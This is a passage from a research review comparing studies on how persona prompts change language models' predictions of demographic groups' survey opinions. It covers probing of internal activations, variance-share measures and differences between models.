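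The final step from internal activity to answer could also weaken group differences. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang predicted the opinions of 22 demographic groups from models' internal activity. Their predictions were 52–66% closer to real answers than the models' own output. They traced the lost accuracy to the unembedding, which converts the final internal state into probabilities for the next word. They also found features in attention heads that respond to particular groups, and altering them moved the output toward or away from those groups' real answers.

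Better predictions don't necessarily mean better knowledge of group differences, though. Robbani's predictions from internal activity were also 21–31% closer to the survey than the model's answers, but using other groups' average answer to the same question did better still. For age and party, the errors were 0.211 and 0.133. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing how people in general answer a question. This may also partly explain the results of Jahanparast and colleagues. In addition, a feature for one group doesn't show what happens when the persona includes a second attribute.

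### Why some personas have too much effect and others almost none

Mistral's output barely changes with identity. This seems to contradict the experiments in which personas have far too much influence, but the studies differ in several ways.

| | Robbani | Bang and colleagues | Suchecki and Florès |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, GPT-6.1-Sol | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini |
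| Attributes in persona | 2 | 6, including party and ideology | 31, without party |
| Questions | Pew, many subjects | Mostly political issues | Politics, trust, religion and well-being |
| Model's output | Probabilities of answer letters | Option probabilities, or one answer from GPT | One answer |
| Measure | Accuracy gained from a swap | Party's variance share against the human one | Variation explained, in human units |

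Some of the contradiction comes from the measures. A model that exaggerates every party difference can have a very high variance share and still gain little accuracy from a swap, because its answers overshoot or correct movements cancel out. Robbani also averages over groups that may differ very little, such as Democrats in two neighboring age groups, while Bang and colleagues compare Democrats with Republicans.

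How researchers read the answers can't explain everything, because Bang and colleagues also used option probabilities for their two open models. Tuning alone doesn't have a large effect on Mistral either. The tuned version's answers were closer to the right group's answers than to another group's in 64% of pairs, so their small shifts were more often correct, but the model's average error rose from 0.37 to 0.66.

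Small base models' answers can also vary with identity. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked base Llama-3.1-8B to distribute a thousand respondents across answer options, its answers for different values of one attribute were 19–23 points apart on average, compared with 7–15 among real people. Some of Llama's gap must be random, because even GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same prompt differed by about 12 points between runs. Robbani's probabilities contain no such random variation. Asking for a thousand respondents may also lead a model to make groups more distinct than asking for a single answer letter does.

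No study has tested how much model size and generation contribute to the conflict. Chen and colleagues found more exaggeration in the more capable model of each family, which fits the idea that larger models respond more strongly to personas. Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave small and large models the same questions and personas, but they measured how models combine attributes, and the degree of collapse hardly changed with size. Robbani ran the swap test only on Mistral-7B. An easy first step would be to compute the share of variance that party explains in Mistral-7B's letter probabilities on Bang and colleagues' questions. If party explained too much of the variation there as well, the measures and questions would account for most of the conflict. If it explained almost none, the conflict would more likely come from differences between the models.
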